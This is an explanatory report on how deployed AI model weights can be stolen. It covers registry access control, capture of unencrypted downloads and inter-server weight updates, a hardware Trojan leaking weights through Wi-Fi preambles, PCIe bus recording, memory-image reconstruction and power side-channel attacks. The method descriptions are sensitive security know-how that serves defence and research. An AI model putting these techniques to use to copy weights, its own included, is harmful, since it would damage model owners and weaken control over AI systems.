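# Theft of deployed AI models through network interception and faulty access control

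## What counts as stealing a deployed model, and where are its copies?

A deployed AI model is a trained model that people are using, whether through a website, inside a company's software or in a phone app. It is stored as a set of files on the computers that run it, and any person or program that can read those files can also copy them. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others keep the files of their strongest models secret and sell access to the answers. Direct capture is taking those files, or the numbers in them, without the owner's permission. People also use "model theft" for acts in which the files never leave the owner's machines. A defence against one kind of theft often does nothing against another.

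### What a model file holds

Most current AI products run on neural networks. A neural network has an architecture, which is the plan of its calculations (how many layers there are, how wide each one is, and what feeds into what), and weights, which are the numbers used in those calculations. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good. OpenAI, quoted by the news site The Decoder, describes weights as "sequences of numbers stored in a file or series of files". A large model usually comes as a folder with several big weight files, a small settings file that records the architecture, and a vocabulary file for turning text into numbers and back.

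Anyone with the weights and the architecture can run the model. The architecture is easier to get. RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, notes in its study of securing model weights that the architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorise, and that many more employees need to know it than need access to the weights. A thief with only the weights might also infer the architecture from how the numbers are arranged.

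The size of the weight files follows from a simple product:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers commonly store each parameter, which is one learned number, in 2 bytes, so a model with 70 billion parameters takes 140 billion bytes, or 140 gigabytes (GB). A model with a trillion parameters at 1 byte each takes 1 terabyte (TB), which is 1,000 GB. Rounding the numbers more coarsely shrinks the files but somewhat reduces the model's quality. At half a byte per parameter, the 70-billion-parameter model takes 35 GB, and a 3-billion-parameter model takes 1.5 GB, which is small enough for a phone.

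RAND said the largest models of 2024 were terabytes in size and expected them to grow. It considered this size an advantage for the defender, because a large transfer is easier to spot or block. But unless the owner caps outgoing traffic, copying the 140 GB model over a connection of one gigabit per second (125 million bytes per second) takes only about 19 minutes, and copying the 1 TB model takes a little over two hours. A thief can also avoid the network entirely by stealing the disk.

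### Where the copies are

Before anyone deploys a model, the training computers save copies of it as they go, and researchers load copies for experiments. Deployment begins at the model registry, a store that holds the versions of a company's models and sends them to the machines that run them. The registry is protected by access control, the rules and mechanisms that decide which person or program may read, copy or change something. The system identifies whoever is asking by a credential, which is a password, a key, or a token that a program presents. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* describes how OpenAI gives researchers only the permissions their work requires, for a limited time, and keeps credentials in a separate, protected store. Staff and programs with permission can therefore read a model in a registry, and so can the administrators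 who grant permissions and anyone who obtains any of their credentials. If someone has set the rules wrongly, anyone on the internet may be able to read it.

Companies also encrypt the stored files, scrambling them with a secret key so that a copy is useless without the key. This protects the files if someone steals a drive, but not if a thief logs in with a valid credential, because the system then unscrambles the files as it would for an employee.

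Next the files cross a network, which splits them into packets, small units that each carry a piece of the content and the addresses of the sender and receiver. At a typical 1,500 bytes per packet, the 140 GB model makes more than 90 million packets. Packet sniffing means recording packets as they pass. The company's network staff can do it, and so can the data centre's operator, an intruder who has taken over a machine on the route, or a government agency that has tapped the cable. The eavesdropper can then put the packets back in order and recover the file, unless the sender encrypted the transfer. TLS, the standard protocol for encrypted connections, scrambles the content before it is sent.

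The packets arrive at a server, where the serving software (the program that loads a model and answers requests to it) usually keeps the files on the local disk so that a restart does not require another download. A service that runs on a hundred servers may therefore have a hundred copies on disk. A server's administrator can read its copy, as can any program with high enough privileges on that machine, and a technician can remove the drive.

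OpenAI points out that nobody can use a model's weights without first decrypting the files and loading them onto a running machine. The company thinks this sets weights apart from other valuable software secrets, because they have to be online all the time, on machines that strangers send requests to. The server decrypts the weights into its main memory and passes them over PCIe, the link between the main processor and the graphics processor (GPU), into the GPU's own memory. GPUs with 80 GB of memory are common, so the 140 GB model needs at least two. From this point the weights are normally unencrypted, unless the hardware encrypts its memory. The operating system, and anyone who controls it, can read them there. Someone with physical access to the machine and the right equipment may also be able to read them off the wiring.

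All of these machines may belong to the model's owner or to a cloud company under contract. RAND also lists on-premises deployment, in which a separate organisation runs the model independently. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), an American nuclear weapons laboratory, announced in August 2025 that its Venado supercomputer was running OpenAI's o3 model on a classified network. Running a model requires its weights, so a working copy of o3 was in the memory of a computer that OpenAI did not own. For deployments in partner countries, OpenAI promises that nobody will gain access without its direct approval, and that it will monitor and audit. Keeping those promises depends on controls that must keep working on hardware in another country.

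A phone app that runs its model offline needs the weights on the phone, either bundled with the app or downloaded on first use. Every user then has a copy, and the phone's owner is the person best placed to read it.

Someone who only types questions into a website gets no copy at all. The weights stay on the server, and only text comes back.

### Four acts that share a name

Academic usage does little to distinguish these acts. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) surveys more than a hundred papers on "model stealing" and the defences against it. In the survey, the term covers obtaining a model's architecture, its learned parameters, its training settings, or only an approximation of its behaviour. The same attacks appear in the papers under names such as copy attack, mimicking attack and duplication attack. Most of the attack papers concern training a substitute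 model on the target's answers, so a reader who looks up model stealing will mostly find work on imitation.

This kind of imitation is called distillation. The imitator sends a model many questions, collects the answers and trains another model on them. RAND's *Model Extraction*, a short guide, rates this as fairly easy where the owner sets no limit on queries. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens (pieces of words) from American models in millions of exchanges (NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...*, 2026). The companies allegedly did this by sending questions and receiving answers through ordinary programming interfaces, cloud providers and resellers that hid who was asking. Distillation produces a new network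 with its own weights, which learns only what the answers reveal. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has argued that such models' abilities may not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Direct capture doesn't have this weakness, because the copy is identical to the original.

LLMjacking is using or reselling access to someone else's running language model without permission. Typically the intruder has found a credential that lets its holder send requests, and the victim pays the bill. The intruder does not need to copy the weights. A leaked key can allow LLMjacking if it permits queries, or theft of the model itself if it permits reading the registry.

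Thieves can also take training methods and code. In 2024, according to Axios, the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Methods and weights are separate assets, so a company can release one and keep the other secret. In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, but did not release the training data and methods behind its most advanced models, Fortune (2025) reported.

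*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compares what a thief gains from stealing a model's weights and from stealing the methods used to build it. A stolen weight file works at once, with no further research. A stolen method is useful only to someone with the computers, data and engineers to apply it, but they can apply it to every later model. The paper's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that uses people's ratings to make a model more helpful. A rival who stole it before publication would have had no model to run, but could have improved every language model they went on to train. Methods are also harder to secure, because they are spread over code, documents and people's heads, and a short conversation can be enough to pass one on. The two assets overlap a little, since Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note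 that weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make them.

### Who might take a copy

What an attacker can reach depends first on the access they start with. An outsider has none and must find a leaked credential, a software flaw or a data store left open. An insider, such as an engineer or administrator, already has some permissions, and the experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. A customer who has physical possession of the machine or phone can take as long as needed. A state can use an outsider's methods with far more people, and can also intercept communications, recruit employees, or use its legal powers over companies in its own country.

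RAND sorts attacking operations into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by what each can spend on a single target, and matches a level of security to each class. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reuse the OC scale.

| Class | People and time | Budget | Who RAND has in mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks |
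| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies; also insiders, who have less money and more access |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

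None of the five definitions mentions customers. This is a small omission for a company that serves its model only from its own data centres, but a customer is the most likely thief of a model shipped in a phone app. That customer may have only the resources of an OC1 hobbyist, but starts with a complete copy of the model file.

Stealing a model is attractive because training one costs far more than running it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and an estimate of less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens. At those 2024 figures, the cost of training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output, or over 11 trillion words. A thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. A 1 TB model needs at least thirteen 80 GB GPUs, which rules out most hobbyists but is unlikely to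 stop a company or a state. On their own hardware, thieves can also run the model without the owner's restrictions and without anyone monitoring its use.

The owner may not know that a model has been stolen, because copying a file leaves the original in place and the service keeps running. A log may record that an account read the weights, but serving software also reads them every time it starts, so the entry looks ordinary unless someone checks which account it was and where the data went. According to RAND, most advanced persistent threats, which are long-running intrusions, go on for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed also said that the public never learned of the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about. Publicly known thefts are therefore a lower bound on the actual number, and nobody outside the intelligence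 services can say how large the difference is. Copying is even harder to detect when the model is stored on a customer's computer or phone, because the customer can read the file there and the machine sends the owner no log.

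## How can a model be captured from network traffic?

A thief can capture a model by recording its files as a server downloads them from a registry. The thief must have access to the network path the packets take, the traffic must be unencrypted or use encryption the thief can defeat, and the recording must be complete or nearly so. The thief needs no registry credential, and the registry logs only the legitimate server's download.

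### From packets to a file

Most file transfers use TCP, the standard protocol for delivering a stream of bytes in order and without gaps. The sending computer labels each packet with a sequence number, which gives the position of its first byte in the stream. A 1,500-byte packet typically carries 1,460 bytes of content, so the first three packets start at positions 0, 1,460 and 2,920, counting from the start of the transfer. If the third arrives before the second, the receiving computer uses the numbers to put them in order. An eavesdropper can do the same with a recording, dropping the extra copy of any packet that was sent twice. The sequence number has 32 bits and returns to zero after about 4.3 GB, so it resets 32 times during the transfer of a 140 GB model, and the eavesdropper's software must keep track of the resets. Free programs that network engineers use to find faults reassemble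 streams this way.

The rebuilt stream starts with a few lines that describe the transfer, usually including the file's length, followed by the file itself. Large downloads often use several connections at once, each fetching a stated range of bytes, and the eavesdropper joins the ranges in byte order.

Model files are easy to recognise. A file in the common safetensors format opens with a list of the name, dimensions and position of every block of numbers in it. Files in GGUF, a format popular for running models on laptops, start with the letters "GGUF" and usually include the architecture settings and vocabulary too, so one captured file can be enough to run the model.

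An eavesdropper's recording may have gaps, because the sender resends packets that the receiver missed but not packets that only the eavesdropper missed. Each lost packet removes 730 parameters at 2 bytes each, so a recorder that drops one packet in a thousand would lose about 70 million parameters of a 70-billion-parameter model. The thief can use the sequence numbers to locate the gaps and fill them with zeros, and the model will probably work almost as well. Losing the opening list does more damage, though someone who knows the architecture could reconstruct it.

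Getting into position is harder. RAND mentions taps on office network cables and on the internet backbone. On a modern wired network, a switch delivers each packet only towards the machine it is addressed to, so a hacked laptop elsewhere in the building records nothing useful. The thief has to control a switch, a router, a cable or one of the two endpoints. Someone who controls an endpoint can usually just copy the file from its disk. Interception is therefore most useful to people who run the network, or have broken into it, but cannot log in to the servers. (The same idea works inside a computer: *Hermes Attack* (2020) rebuilt models from packets recorded on the PCIe link.)

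### Downloads and updates

A server usually fetches its model from the registry over HTTP or from a shared network drive. The standard client tools for the large cloud storage services default to HTTPS, which encrypts HTTP traffic with TLS. Self-hosted registries vary more. MLflow, a widely used open-source registry, uses plain HTTP until an administrator adds TLS. NFS, the usual protocol for shared drives on Linux, also sends file contents unencrypted by default. A company that trusts its internal network may never change either default.

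Encrypting a download takes little processor time, so speed is not a good reason to skip it. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that one core of a current server processor can encrypt nearly 14 GB per second. At that rate, a single core can encrypt the 140 GB model in about ten seconds.

Some serving programs also transfer models on request. Ollama, which runs models on a user's own machine, can pull a model from a registry or push one to it. It uses HTTPS unless the caller sets an option that permits insecure connections. With that option on, anyone along the network path can record the model. A push is riskier than a pull because an attacker who can send commands to the program can choose where the model goes, without having to intercept traffic. Access control determines whether outsiders can send those commands.

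Every update of a deployed model sends another copy over the network, and sometimes that copy is small. Many companies take a model with published weights and train an adapter, a small extra set of weights that changes the model's behaviour. The adapter is the only secret part and may be just a few hundred megabytes, so a thief can record it in one short transfer and combine it with the public model.

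Updates to phones and other devices mostly travel encrypted. Current versions of Android and iOS block plain HTTP in apps by default, although developers can make exceptions. Intercepting someone else's update to a consumer app gains a thief very little, since anyone can install the app and receive the same file. Interception matters more for equipment that strangers cannot buy, such as a factory's inspection cameras or a military sensor, whose makers write their own update software and choose their own defaults.

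### Links between GPU servers

A model too large for one server runs on several, each holding part of the weights. While answering questions, the servers exchange intermediate results but not weights, because each server has already loaded its part. A recording of this traffic may expose users' data and could be used to train an imitation, but it does not contain the model itself. Weights cross these links when the operator loads or updates the model.

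The most frequent updates happen in reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. One set of machines runs the current model to produce attempts, and another adjusts the weights. With vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models, the second set sends new weights to the first after each training step or batch of steps (vLLM, 2026). The model in transit may be a version the company has not yet released.

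Hao, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Sharded Weight Transfer with Ray Direct Transport (RDT) in vLLM*, timed the transfer of Kimi K2's weights, which take about 2 TB, from training machines to serving machines. They used 32 machines for training and 16 for serving, each with eight GPUs. One update moved four full copies of the weights, 7.9 TB in total, in 7.53 seconds. Each copy went to a group of four serving machines. Kimi K2's developer publishes its weights, but a company with a secret model of that size would generate similar traffic. The transfer procedure includes no encryption step.

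Recording such an update would still be difficult. Each copy arrives at about 260 GB per second, spread over all the network links of four servers. If one drive can write 5 GB per second, the thief needs a tap on every link and more than fifty drives writing at once. But a thief who misses part of one update can record it from the next. A single training step usually changes the weights only slightly, so a model assembled from neighbouring versions would probably work.

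An older method makes eavesdropping easier. NCCL, NVIDIA's library for moving data among GPUs, can broadcast the full weights to every serving process, which keeps its share and discards the rest, so the links into a single server carry the whole model. NCCL is the default for weight updates, according to vLLM's *Weight Transfer* documentation. Hao and colleagues designed their replacement to save time and memory by sending each GPU only the part it will use, which also spreads the model over many links. It sends the names and dimensions of the weights once, at the start, and then only tightly packed numbers, so an eavesdropper who missed the start would capture only unlabeled numbers.

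None of these links is encrypted by default. vLLM's *Security* page describes all communication between servers as "insecure by default" and tells operators to put the machines on an isolated network. vLLM builds partly on PyTorch, the most common software library for neural networks. PyTorch's security policy, *SECURITY.md*, says that its distributed features send messages unencrypted and include no authorisation, for performance reasons. They also accept connections from anywhere, and anybody who can reach them can run code with the privileges of the user running PyTorch. An intruder on that network would have little reason to record packets, because they could run a program that reads the weights directly. In Dynamo, NVIDIA's software for serving models on many machines, encryption between the front end and the worker machines is also off unless the operator turns it on, according to NVIDIA's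 *TCP TLS* page. Those streams carry questions and answers, not weights.

Cloud companies may encrypt traffic between the servers they rent out. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, encrypts all traffic between its data centres (AWS, 2025). Inside a data centre, only some types of virtual machine have network hardware that encrypts traffic automatically. AWS keeps a list of these types and the conditions for each, which customers have to check for the GPU machines they rent. In November 2025, it introduced a tool that finds resources "unintentionally allowing plaintext traffic", which suggests that customers do not always know which of their connections are unencrypted.

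### What encryption costs on fast links

The links between GPU servers are usually unencrypted because they have to be fast. Many use RDMA (remote direct memory access), in which a network card reads or writes another computer's memory directly, bypassing the operating system, where software would normally encrypt the data. *RoCE BALBOA* (2025) notes that RoCE v2, the form of RDMA used on Ethernet networks, leaves the addressing information and contents of packets exposed. The lack of encryption has largely confined RDMA to traffic within a cluster, according to *The Computer System Trail* (2026), though some network cards now encrypt in hardware, for example with Google's PSP protocol.

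In *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers*, Bångsbo, Hersi and colleagues (2026) tried a cheaper approach than buying such cards by programming the network switch to encrypt RDMA packets. Unencrypted RDMA had reached 37.2 gigabits per second on their equipment. Encrypted RDMA reached only 1.9, because the switch had to send each packet round its circuits ten times for every 16 bytes of content. The encrypted test used small packets, so the two speeds are not strictly comparable, but the switch is clearly far too slow for moving large models. It also turned identical 16-byte blocks into identical encrypted blocks, a known weakness that leaves patterns visible.

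GPU makers offer encryption as part of confidential computing, which runs a program in hardware-isolated, encrypted memory designed to be unreadable to the machine's operator. It slowed training considerably in early tests. In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on four GPUs with encrypted links and found that each step took 8.68 times as long on average as it did without protection, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL, a language model. The GPUs exchanged many small messages, and every message had to be encrypted and checked at both ends. Packing the data into fewer, larger messages greatly reduced the slowdown, but GPT-2-XL still took about three times as long.

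Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, measured much smaller slowdowns in 2026 on NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs. They ran the same workloads with protection on and off, on one server with eight GPUs. Protection reduced the speed of serving a large model by about 1.5% on four GPUs and 3% on eight, and the speed of training by 10 to 13%. The loss was up to about 14% for requests with long questions and short answers, and 30 to 40% for software not adapted to the protected mode. Lee and colleagues split the work among GPUs differently, so newer hardware may explain only part of the improvement.

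Both experiments measured links inside one machine, and the problem is still open for links between machines. Asad and Grunseid report that turning on confidential computing blocks the direct route from network card to GPU memory, but they did not measure the effect on performance. Data must instead pass through the main processors at both ends, over an encrypted path that carries about 10 GB per second for each GPU. In the Kimi K2 update, each of the 128 serving GPUs received about 62 GB, so the transfer over that path would take at least six seconds. Many training runs could tolerate such a delay between steps. The exchange of intermediate results during training would be affected more because it happens constantly.

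### Weights hidden in Wi-Fi frames

A compromised chip could broadcast a model's weights to a thief who has no access to the network. In *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels*, Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues (2025) designed a malicious change to a chip that contains both an AI accelerator and a Wi-Fi transmitter. The attacker is the chip's designer or manufacturer, or someone who has paid one of them. After the customer loads a private model onto the device, the hidden circuit reads the weights from memory and leaks them in the device's normal Wi-Fi traffic. An accomplice within range, roughly 30 to 50 metres indoors, records the signal with a modified receiver.

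The bits are in the preamble, a fixed pattern at the start of each Wi-Fi frame that helps the receiver detect the frame and synchronise with it. The first part of the preamble uses 12 frequencies. The circuit hides one bit in each of eight of them, making the frequency 15% weaker for a 1 and leaving it unchanged for a 0. The other four stay at normal strength, and the accomplice's receiver averages them to judge whether each of the eight is weak. An ordinary receiver discards the preamble after synchronising. Barbaza and colleagues measured no extra errors in the legitimate connection at 15%, but it began to degrade at 20%. Wi-Fi encrypts a frame's contents but not its preamble, so encryption has no effect on the leak.

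The chip saves circuitry by storing a table of 256 ready-made preambles, one for each possible byte. The modified design used about 1% more of the test board's logic than the clean one.

Each frame leaks one byte. A full-sized frame and its acknowledgement, including the pauses between them, take about 322 microseconds, so the data rate is

1 byte ÷ 0.000322 seconds ≈ 3,105 bytes per second

This assumes that the device transmits continuously. The next table gives the time needed for each test model. With a strong signal, one pass was enough for all of them. With a weaker signal, at the lower limit for reliable fast Wi-Fi, about 7 bits in 10,000 arrived wrong. For MobileNetV3-Large, that is roughly 120,000 wrong bits, and the stolen model's accuracy collapsed. A single wrong bit can do serious harm because it may change the exponent of a 32-bit number and make a small weight enormous.

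An attacker can correct bit errors by recording the model several times and taking a majority vote on each bit. If errors are independent and each bit has probability p of being wrong, a vote among three copies gets a bit wrong with probability about 3p². For p = 0.0007 that is 1.5 in a million, consistent with the measured rate of below 10 in a million. Nine copies brought the error rate below 1 in 100 million, which was low enough for every model tested.

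| Model | Size | One pass | Weaker signal, with enough repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 (reads handwritten digits), 8-bit | 0.06 MB | 20 seconds | 20 seconds (1 pass) |
| LeNet-5, 32-bit | 0.25 MB | 79 seconds | about 4 minutes (3 passes) |
| YOLO11n (finds objects in images) | 10.5 MB | 56 minutes | about 8 hours (9 passes) |
| Gesture-recognition network | 17 MB | 1 hour 31 minutes | about 14 hours (9 passes) |
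| MobileNetV3-Large (classifies images) | 21.9 MB | 1 hour 58 minutes | about 18 hours (9 passes) |

The radio part of the attack is convincing, since Barbaza and colleagues built both the transmitter and the receiver and measured real signals. The theft itself is less fully demonstrated, because their board had no room for an AI accelerator and they fed the weights in from outside. Nobody has yet shown the circuit taking weights from a working accelerator's memory. The accomplice also has to know the architecture already.

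Model size limits the method even more. Leaking MobileNetV3-Large in full-sized frames takes about 33 GB of ordinary Wi-Fi traffic. The 1.5 GB phone model from the first section would need more than five days of continuous transmission, and the 140 GB model about 17 months. So the method threatens small, specialised models in cameras, sensors and similar devices. Device owners would have trouble finding the circuit, because this generally requires design files or a clean chip for comparison, and they have neither. A neural network trained on recorded signals can detect this particular channel, but it may miss a new design.

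### What encrypted traffic still shows

TLS hides the contents of a transfer but not which machines are communicating, when, or how much data they send. Someone watching a model registry's traffic can see 140 GB go to a new server and infer that a company has deployed a model with about 70 billion 16-bit parameters or 140 billion 8-bit ones. If the company uses a published model, the sizes of the individual files may reveal which one.

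Many chat services send an answer in small pieces as the model produces it, so packet sizes depend on the lengths of the pieces, and the gaps between packets depend on the model's speed. An observer who has recorded these patterns from known models can sometimes identify which one is answering. Providers can obscure the patterns by sending the text in larger batches or adding filler data.

None of this reveals the weights. Packet sizes and timings depend mostly on the question and on how busy the server is. Even if each packet's size and timing revealed 10 bits of information about the weights, an observer would need 112 billion packets to collect the 1.12 trillion bits in the 140 GB model. That is 112 million answers of a thousand packets each. The encrypted contents don't help either, because without the key they look like random data.

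RAND reports that many experts consider it infeasible to extract a full set of weights through side channels, such as a machine's power use or radio emissions, because these leak so little information. But a side channel can leak an encryption key, which may be only 32 bytes long. The owner's TLS configuration determines whether a stolen key can also decrypt traffic recorded earlier.

### How often this happens

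The open links are well documented, including by PyTorch and vLLM themselves, but none of the works cited here reports a confirmed theft of a model from live network traffic. RAND's catalogue of attack methods lists "capturing the model weights in transit" as one possible use of eavesdropping. RAND looked for evidence of successful use in the real world, but its examples are laser microphones that the Soviet Union used to listen to conversations by 1947 and a flaw in the video-call program Zoom, neither of which involved a model. *Hermes Attack* and the Wi-Fi channel are research demonstrations.

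A passive tap leaves no trace on the servers, so a lack of reported cases is weak evidence that models are never stolen this way. Still, most thieves have easier options. A leaked credential or an open data store gives them the complete file, with nothing to reassemble, and they can download it whenever they choose. Interception makes more sense for an intelligence agency that already taps a cable for other purposes. If an unencrypted model passed along that cable, the agency would need little more than disk space to keep a copy.

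## How can a model be read from the wiring and memory of a computer?

Some AI companies sell servers, cameras or vehicle computers with a model already installed, and charge a licence fee, which *Hermes Attack* puts at around a million dollars a year for some models. The seller encrypts the disk and locks the software so that the buyer can use the model but not copy its files. But the buyer owns the hardware, and can open the case, attach instruments and run the machine as often as necessary. To produce an answer, the machine has to decrypt the weights, send them to a processor and do arithmetic with them. Researchers have recovered models, or parts of them, at each of these steps.

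### Recording the link to the graphics processor

*Hermes Attack* was the first demonstration of this kind of theft. It assumes that the seller has protected the machine well, with an encrypted disk, a main processor that handles the model in isolated memory, and a GPU that nobody else uses. The weights still cross the PCIe link to the GPU unencrypted. The attacker connects a protocol analyser, an instrument for debugging PCIe devices, between the GPU and the motherboard, then has the machine process a single image.

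The recording is hard to interpret because NVIDIA does not publish the format of its GPU commands, and the packets don't include the type of layer the GPU is computing. Processing one image produced between 1 million and 4.3 million data packets, of which only 1% to 2% were useful. The researchers therefore did much of the work in advance, in what they call the offline phase.

They first sent made-up data to a GPU many times and looked for it in the recordings. This showed them that a command begins with nine 4-byte words, which include an address in the GPU's memory, the size of the data and the type of command. The two types that matter for the theft are the one that copies data to the GPU and the one that starts a program there.

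Next they ran models whose structure they already knew, while NVIDIA's profiling tool listed each GPU program as it ran. Different types of layer use different programs. A convolution layer, which slides small filters over an image, uses one set, and a pooling layer, which shrinks the image, uses another. Most developers take these programs ready-made from NVIDIA's libraries, so the same code appears in the traffic of many unrelated models. The researchers stored each program's code in a database with its layer type, and noted where settings such as filter size appear in the command.

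The online phase is the theft itself, and software does most of it:

1. It sorts the packets. The GPU asks for data in order, but the replies can arrive out of order. Each reply carries the tag of its request, so the software can join the replies that belong together and arrange them in the order of the requests.
2. It searches for the known command openings and discards packets that belong to no useful command.
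3. It rebuilds the architecture. The database gives the layer type for each program that the GPU starts. If one program writes its result to an address and another reads from there, the two layers are connected.
4. It finds the weights. Starting from the address where a layer reads its weights, the software works back to the command that first copied them to the GPU. It has to allow for extra copies that the GPU makes in its own memory, and for addresses that the GPU uses again for other data.

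For the largest blocks of weights, the command does not give a size. The software calculates it from the layer's settings:

weights in a convolution layer = filter width × filter height × input channels × output channels

A layer with 3 × 3 filters, 64 input channels and 64 output channels has 36,864 weights, for example.

The researchers tried this on three NVIDIA consumer cards (GT 730, GTX 1080 Ti and RTX 2080 Ti) and three image classifiers: a ResNet with about 274,000 parameters, a model with 545,000 trained on the MNIST set of handwritten digits, and a VGG model with 15 million. Rebuilding a model took 5 to 17 minutes. On 10,000 test images, every copy had exactly the same accuracy as its original: 98.25% for MNIST, 93.59% for VGG and 91.45% for ResNet. The copies lacked the originals' dropout layers, but these do nothing after training.

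The attack depends on weights crossing the link unencrypted, which isn't unique to small image models. In principle, it should also work on a data-centre GPU running a large language model, though *Hermes Attack* tested neither data-centre GPUs nor large language models. Working out the architecture might even be easier, because language models mostly repeat one block of layers many times, and if the seller adapted a published model, the buyer can look the architecture up.

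The main difficulty is the volume of data. The analyser could hold 4 GB in each direction, and the researchers expected a 500 MB image model to overflow it slightly, because commands and other overhead made the traffic several times larger than the model. They pointed to another analyser that could hold 64 GB, which is less than half the size of a 140 GB model. Current data-centre GPUs commonly use PCIe 5.0, which can carry about 63 GB per second in each direction, so traffic at full speed would fill that buffer in about a second. If the model is split over several GPUs, each link needs its own analyser.

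*Hermes Attack* proposes recording a large model a few layers at a time over repeated runs, but does not test this. A language model's weights normally cross the link only when the server loads them, so the buyer would have to restart the machine for each part, and would also need a new database for the GPU programs in use today. The attack does not work if the processor and GPU encrypt the link, as they can on newer confidential-computing hardware.

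### Copying the memory

A buyer who can copy the contents of the memory doesn't need an analyser. *AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to rebuild models from such copies, developed for accident investigators. A self-driving car may keep training its model after the sale, so that no other copy has quite the same weights, and after a crash investigators need the version that was in the car. A thief could use the same method. The software, called AiP, works from one image (a complete copy) of the main memory and one of the GPU memory that the model's program is using.

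The researchers took both images with existing software: a forensic tool for the main memory and a debugging feature of NVIDIA's for the GPU. This requires control of the operating system, which the buyer of a locked machine may first have to gain through a software flaw. Since that control often gives access to the model file too, a memory image is mainly useful if the file is encrypted on disk, or if the weights have changed since the machine loaded them. (Thieves can also copy encrypted models from a phone's memory.)

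GPU memory holds the weights as long runs of unlabeled numbers, so AiP also needs the labels, which are in main memory. It finds the program that runs the model, usually written in Python, and searches the list of objects that Python keeps to manage its memory. One of these objects represents the model and leads to the name and dimensions of every layer. AiP then looks for records with matching names and dimensions, discards those that are out of date or point to invalid addresses, and follows the rest to the weights. One model had 849 invalid records that otherwise looked right. Finally, AiP creates an empty model with the same structure and fills in the weights.

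Oygenblik and colleagues tested five kinds of model in three versions each of PyTorch and TensorFlow, another library for neural networks. AiP recovered all 30 models with every layer and weight, and each copy had the same accuracy as its original. The largest had 94.6 million parameters. Recovery took between 74 seconds and 11 minutes for PyTorch, and between 17 minutes and almost six hours for TensorFlow, which links its records less directly. AiP also recovered two models while they were still training, using ten memory images of each, taken five minutes apart.

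A 70-billion-parameter model is about 740 times larger than the largest model in the test, but size alone may not be a serious obstacle to the search. In one version of TensorFlow, a model with 34 times as many parameters as another took about twice as long to recover, and in the next version it took slightly less time. AiP would need new definitions for the way current serving software arranges its records, and the thief would have to copy the memory of every GPU involved. AiP cannot recover the model if the hardware stops the operating system from reading the model's memory.

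Even when a chip encrypts its memory, the addresses it uses can reveal a model's architecture. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025), a survey of such leaks, describes an attack that Hua, Zhang and Suh published in 2018 on a specialised AI chip that encrypted everything in its external memory. The attackers could see where the chip read and wrote, but not the contents. Each layer writes its output to memory and the next layer reads it back from the same place, which shows where one layer ends and how large its output is. For AlexNet, an image classifier, this left only 24 possible architectures.

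Some chips save time by not storing outputs that are zero, and this reveals a little about the weights. Suppose that only one input, x, is not zero. The output before the zeros are dropped is

weight × x + bias

where the bias is a constant that the model learned in training. The attacker changes x until the output switches between zero and a positive number. At that point the expression equals zero, so weight ÷ bias = −1 ÷ x. The attacker learns the ratio of each weight to its bias, but not the weight itself.

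### Measuring power and radio emissions

Many small devices have the main processor and the GPU on the same chip, so there is no PCIe link between them to record. The buyer can still measure how much power the chip draws, or hold a probe over it and record its electromagnetic field. Both vary slightly with the numbers the chip is processing.

A single recording can reveal parts of the architecture, because different types of layer produce visibly different patterns. Extracting weights takes many recordings and a statistical method, correlation power analysis, that cryptographers developed for stealing encryption keys. The attacker needs to know the architecture and the inputs. As a layer multiplies inputs by weights, it keeps a running total:

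new total = old total + weight × input

The chip overwrites the old total with the new one, and each bit that changes takes a little energy. Going from 0101 to 0110, for instance, changes two bits. The attacker tries every plausible value for the first weight, works out how many bits each would change for thousands of different inputs, and compares these predictions with the measurements. The value whose predictions correlate best with the measurements is probably the right one. The attacker then uses it to work out the next weight, and continues through this layer and the ones after it.

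Mohammadi and colleagues' BarraCUDA attack extracted weights this way from an NVIDIA Jetson Nano, a small computer for robots and cameras. It needed about 15 million recordings, which took ten days. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) needed considerably fewer on a newer board, the Jetson Orin Nano. A GPU runs threads in groups of 32. BarraCUDA predicted the energy use of one thread, whereas *Kraken* added up the effects of all the threads in a group that use the same weight.

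The attack recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small two-layer network. Horvath and colleagues give the average number of recordings needed as 100,000 in one place and 300,000 in another. At BarraCUDA's pace of about 17 a second, 300,000 would take roughly five hours. The researchers set most of the inputs to zero so that each result depended on a single weight. An attacker can't do this with a language model, because it first converts words into fixed lists of numbers.

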